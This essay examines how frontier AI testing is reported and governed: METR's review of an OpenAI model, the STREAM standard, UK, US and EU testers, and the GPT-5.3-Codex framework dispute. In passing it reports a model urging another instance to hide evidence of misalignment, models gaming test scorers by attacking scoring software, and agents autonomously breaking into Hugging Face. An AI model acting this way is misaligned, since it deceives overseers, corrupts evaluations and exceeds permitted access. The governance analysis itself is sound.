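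METR found some of the model's bad behaviour reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company able to catch and report these incidents would probably also notice more serious tendencies. It also thought it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults. Critics who treat every published failure as a scandal therefore give companies a reason to share fewer.

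OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol, as they did for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's later agreement with Anthropic does not give Anthropic this right.

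### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to write STREAM. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting it partially and nothing otherwise. Among other things, it should give:

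- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- an example question and answer
- the number of questions and runs, and the method of scoring
- the techniques testers used to draw out the model's ability
- the evidence that would have changed the conclusion
- the time staff had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant

In one of the standard's examples, a company decides how it will interpret a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would lead to more tests. Because the company registers these rules with an outsider before the test, it can't move the threshold after seeing the score.

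STREAM grades only the report, so a company could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks. This is a sensible limit, because a full description lets others see that the test was poor.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partially met by at least one, and seven were met by none. For their best-documented benchmarks, OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19.

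The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. Its version asked for a single answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a slightly different set of questions and required models to identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that an easier format might hide a difference between the models.

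Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the human scores on one test came from a harder version. Gemini's results sound much less alarming when they are compared only with those of earlier models.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they applied it to reports that companies had published before it existed. They did let the companies challenge their judgements before finalising them. They chose three of the most detailed reports, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse in spring 2025. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

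### Reasons to withhold details

Some details could help an attacker, such as a question about modifying a pathogen or a description of how testers got past a model's refusals. McCaslin and colleagues therefore allow companies to redact questions, provided readers can still see what kind of task it was. Their example omits the pathogen's name and four steps of a laboratory protocol, but includes a note that the steps run to about 600 words. Readers can still tell that the test demanded a detailed procedure and that the question was average in difficulty. Anthropic gave no example from its 33-question bioweapons test for Claude Opus 4, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the test required planning or only the recall of facts.

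Published questions may end up in later models' training data, which is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but publishing one question does little damage.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the methods that get the most out of a model may be commercially valuable. STREAM proposes that the company give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then states publicly that it has seen them and what it can confirm. That statement is useful only if the body is free to withhold it, and an evaluator that depends on the company for access may not be.

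Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication could ever be enough, since many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would send full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. A redacted version with every gap marked is better than a summary, because readers can see where something is missing and roughly how much, whereas a summary can omit an awkward result without readers being able to tell.

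None of these reasons justifies withholding the dates of a test, the number of runs or whether the safeguards were on. The last of these is especially important because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, reports sometimes include only results from a model with its safeguards on. A company might have to protect a tester's identity, but it can at least disclose whether a government was involved.

A team close to a launch may not have time to write all this down. But many of STREAM's criteria can be met in a few sentences, and a company needs most of the information anyway to decide on a release. A reasonable rule would require companies to publish the results, the main testing conditions and their reasoning on the day of release, and the full methods within a few weeks.

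A report on release day comes too late for people worried about models that companies already use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose these models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. Some of this information could go in public system cards and some in private reports to regulators, which suit models whose existence is still secret.

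### What government testers publish

UK AISI has published detailed results on OpenAI's recent models and disclosed its own mistakes, such as the configuration error in its simulated company network. But the institute may not report publicly on every model. Five months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, TIME learned from Google that UK AISI had received the model.

American testers published results before administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. Reed and colleagues cite a report on the pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published in December 2024. The pause therefore seems to be a policy choice, since NIST had already published results without an evident security problem.

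The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 allows less disclosure. The government could announce that it had reviewed a model, and perhaps whether the model qualified as a covered frontier model, but it could not publish the tasks or explain in detail how it scored them. Models could cheat on a hacking benchmark in the same kind of way that METR found. If a model gets the answer by attacking the scoring software, testers have to decide whether that counts as success, and their decision could put the model above or below the threshold. Outside researchers would not know which rule the testers had used.

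STREAM's use of outside confirmation could be adapted to this case. Experts with security clearance who do not work for the NSA could examine the tasks and the scoring. Without revealing any questions, they could then state publicly whether they found the tasks and scoring sound and whether they disagreed with the agency about any result.

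## Who decides what the norm requires

Publishing a test in full shows outsiders how a company tested its model, but someone still has to decide whether the testing was adequate. This takes three separate powers: to define the requirement, to check whether the company met it, and to penalize the company if it didn't. Suppose a rule gives outside evaluators "sufficient time" with a model. One body might define that as 20 business days, and another might inspect the company's records and find that the evaluators had five. Unless some body can also fine the company or delay the release, the company may have little reason to give evaluators more time in the future.

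Aviation regulators usually hold all three powers. In frontier AI, they are spread across companies, several governments and a few non-profits, which often disagree.

### Three theories of disputed norms

Many of the promises about testing have no court to interpret them. International lawyers have long studied rules like these, and their theories lead to some predictions about how the meaning of "adequate testing" will develop.

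In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), legal scholar Harold Koh described a repeated process in which one party challenges another's conduct and the other has to explain what it thinks the rule means. Officials then build that interpretation into domestic law and routine procedures, and after enough rounds they follow the rule largely out of habit. The process includes companies and campaign groups as well as states. On Koh's account, public challenges should gradually tie AI developers to their own explanations. For example, a company that says a safeguard applies only under a certain condition would find it harder to refuse the safeguard once that condition holds.

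Ian Johnstone's *Treaty Interpretation* (1991) borrowed from literary theory the idea that readers share habits which limit what a text can plausibly mean. The main readers of a treaty are the officials who negotiate and apply it, along with a wider circle of experts. A government can adopt a strained reading, but it must defend that reading to people who know the subject and whose cooperation it needs. In AI, the equivalent readers are safety researchers, evaluators and company staff. Johnstone's theory predicts that developers will avoid interpretations these people would find absurd. It also implies that developers will be less restrained where experts cannot read the text, as with the White House framework, or where experts depend on the developer for access.

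Antje Wiener, a political scientist, argued in *A Theory of Contestation* (2014) that people with different backgrounds give the same norm different meanings, so disputes are normal. Disputes can strengthen a norm if the people it affects help work out what it means. If those people can only protest after a violation, they are less likely to accept the norm as legitimate. On this view, testing rules that a few companies and officials write in private will keep causing disputes, even if every company follows them.

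### The White House and UK AISI

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Mint. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was already the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

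UK AISI had already gone without access to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", so the limited release may explain the decision just as well as the White House request does. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model. De Zoete pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

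The dispute was about who tests first, and the order affects how long each tester has. Suppose a company has a nearly finished model 40 days before launch. If both governments start testing right away, UK AISI could have the model for all 40 days. If it must wait for a 30-day American review, it has ten days, too few for full red-teaming. Any delay in the American review would shorten the British test further unless the company postponed the launch.

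Britain could not legally insist, since UK AISI gets models only because developers agree to supply them. The American request may not have been legally binding either. But in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which gave both companies good reason to take the request seriously.

British ministers lobbied against the policy. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The next day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III with bringing together ministers and technology executives.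 UK AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which would have required OpenAI's cooperation.

The public evidence for the reversal comes mainly from the British side. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Narayan was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

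Koh's theory explains part of this episode, because the British challenge seems to have changed American policy. But access that depends on ministers lobbying the White House is not yet routine. Johnstone's theory explains less, because although technical staff at the British and American institutes may well agree on what good testing involves, a White House office outside that group decided who could do the testing.

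### GPT-5.3-Codex and one row of a table

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High for hacking, its first launch at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that the company had skipped safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explained that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so violating a framework could break the law.

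The disagreement is about one row of a table in the framework, the row for models at High in hacking. One column lists the measures that OpenAI must take, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The column beside it describes the risks, one of which is a rise in ordinary cyberattacks. Another is that a model could get past OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring, but the framework describes this risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without a human directing it.

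OpenAI applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguards as well. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concedes that the wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that High hacking ability alone triggers the safeguards. According to the card, OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

This interpretation has some support in the text. Safeguards against misalignment make most sense when a model might escape its restrictions. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a report on such safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any category.

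However, the drafters wrote one condition into the list of measures, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and they could have added autonomy as another. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, gives some idea of how a careful reader understood the text before anyone had a stake in the dispute. The post said that High hacking ability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was more certain, writing that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project has the better reading, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

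OpenAI's position on the facts is weaker. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of work at a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that expert judgement, including from the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results. If the company had required the same certainty for both abilities, it would have needed the extra safeguards even on its own interpretation.

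The system card also contains evidence that should have made OpenAI more cautious. CAISI found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. This does not prove that the model can work autonomously over long periods, because CAISI's specialists may have guided some of the work. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it accepted that this fell short of what a safeguards report would require.

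### How the attack on Hugging Face revived the dispute

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, reportedly operating on their own for days. That seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on in February. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*).

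Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, which would have obliged OpenAI to pause development. Calvin and Johnston thought they probably had. But Johnston noted that part of the definition refers to zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker, "of all severity levels". The break-in might not have demonstrated that range. A model can also reach Critical by taking only a general goal and devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. The incident looks closer to this second criterion.

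OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for hacking to Astra on 1 September.

These events fit Koh's theory fairly well. In February, OpenAI defended itself with a narrower interpretation, and five months later its critics could hold it to that interpretation. But OpenAI was slow to write that interpretation into its rules. In February it had promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework, but in September it was still linking to the 2025 text. For those seven months, its stated position depended on a note in one model's system card.

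California officials did not settle the matter when critics raised it. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attorney general has since sued OpenAI, and the court may interpret the company's safety promises if its judgment depends on them.

A court might first have to decide which document SB 53 enforces. OpenAI also has its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, so its lawyers could argue that the law enforces that document instead. Johnston describes the law as little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and even a clear ruling would have limited value because OpenAI could comply afterwards by publishing a weaker promise, with its reasons.

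Other states complained to OpenAI in a multistate letter on 4 August that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The officials treated containment as part of adequate testing, although the 2023 and 2024 commitments do not explicitly require it.

### The European Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has held all three powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. It can demand documents, access a model to run its own tests and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB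 53. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn.

The European Commission plans to begin with technical discussions with developers rather than penalties. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these discussions as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. This approach suits unsettled terms such as "appropriate", because officials can explain what they expect before punishing anyone. But because the discussions are private, other companies and independent evaluators do not learn from them what officials expect.

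The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluation and how companies monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. She confirmed that the recipients of the two sets included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers.

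The Commission had not opened formal investigations. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* described the requests for information as a step that can precede them. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for such evaluations and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by Heise.

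Virkkunen also said that assessing the latest models takes expertise and enough time, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how external evaluations should work. This guidance may affect ordinary testing more than the threat of a fine, since the EU Code leaves companies to argue over which grade of method is "appropriate". A company that ignored advice from the body that will judge its compliance would be taking a risk. Publishing the guidance would make it more useful, because evaluators could then cite it when a developer offers them only three days for testing.

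Officials can also describe the norm differently from the text they enforce. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Taken literally, this would have kept GPT-6 Astra out of Europe once OpenAI rated it Critical. The Code, however, allows a release if safeguards make the risk acceptable. Her remark is not binding, and EU courts can review the Commission's decisions.

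The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With too few specialists, the office would have to rely more on what companies tell it, even where the law allows it to inspect for itself.

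### The White House Accord, the FRONTIER Act and the institutes' network

The American government has not given any one body comparable powers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

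OpenAI has claimed that its agreements with four outside assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord. An overseer could decide whether they do, and according to the Associated Press, Trump has promised to name one. In early October, he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is an obvious candidate to oversee the accord too, but he could not fine a company for breaking it, because it has no legal force.

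The Super Intelligence Force may try to do more than write its report. According to Rozen, it said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Incident reports would help officials judge whether testing was adequate by showing where earlier tests had failed. How far companies comply may depend on what the government can do to those that refuse.

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the bill could take some authority away from the NSA by moving oversight to civilian leadership.

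Government testing institutes also have an international network. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and they have run joint tests to compare their methods. The network can help them agree on how to measure a model's abilities, but it cannot order a developer to supply a model or delay a release.

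This is the kind of expert community that Johnstone described, and it could develop shared definitions of terms such as "sufficient access". Turning those definitions into common rules would require political agreement. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

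### Whether developers can choose the mildest reading

The table shows how the three powers are divided.

| Body | Define adequate testing | Inspect | Impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Write their own frameworks | Run their own tests and choose most outside evaluators | Can hold back their own models |
| NSA | Sets and applies the hacking threshold | Models that companies submit voluntarily | None under the executive order |
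| US Commerce Department | Voluntary guidance through NIST | Tests through CAISI (now CAISSI), by agreement | Export controls, as in June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Published methods, which others may adopt | By agreement with developers | None |
| European Commission | Guidance under the AI Act, subject to EU courts | Can demand documents and access to models | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
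| California | Leaves the content to developers | Receives summaries of risks from internal use | Civil penalties of up to $1 million |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | Proposals and voluntary standards | Within the terms each developer grants | Critical reports, where the terms allow |

The effect of this division depends on whether a company has to satisfy several authorities or can choose among them. Suppose three authorities interpret "sufficient time" as five, ten and 20 business days. A company that must satisfy all three will give evaluators 20 days, but one that can choose which to follow can give them five and still say that it meets a recognised standard.

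European law pushes companies towards the strictest interpretation, because a developer cannot comply with the AI Act by meeting an easier American standard. But the Act requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the European market. A developer could launch in the United States first and finish the European assessment a month later, when millions of Americans might already be using the model.

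American arrangements leave more room for the mildest interpretation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI interpreted its own rule, found that the model fell outside it and released the model. Its critics could argue in public but could not get a prompt ruling. As Koh would predict, their arguments limited what OpenAI could plausibly claim later, but too late to affect the February release.

Letting several bodies inspect models is much less risky than letting several bodies define what adequate testing requires. UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks revealed a problem with GPT-6 Astra that did not show up in OpenAI's more favourable results. A second inspector can therefore improve safety even if both inspectors apply the same standard. But if there are several competing definitions, a company can look for the one that is easiest to meet.

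Secrecy makes this worse, because a company may be able to claim that it meets a standard its critics cannot read. It also excludes many of the people Wiener thought should help interpret a norm. Smaller developers and advocacy groups have objected to the White House framework on these grounds. The EU Code was published after wide consultation, so Wiener's theory implies that people will accept it more readily, but enforcement is too recent to test this.

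Regulators could reduce the problem by ruling on unclear rules before a release, as many tax authorities do for companies. OpenAI knew before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex that its framework was ambiguous. Under such a system, it could have sent its interpretation to California and received a published answer within, say, ten business days. The state would need staff able to judge a claim about long-range autonomy, and SB 53 would have to give them that role. Without such staff, an official might simply approve the company's interpretation, which would give OpenAI a government ruling to show its critics.
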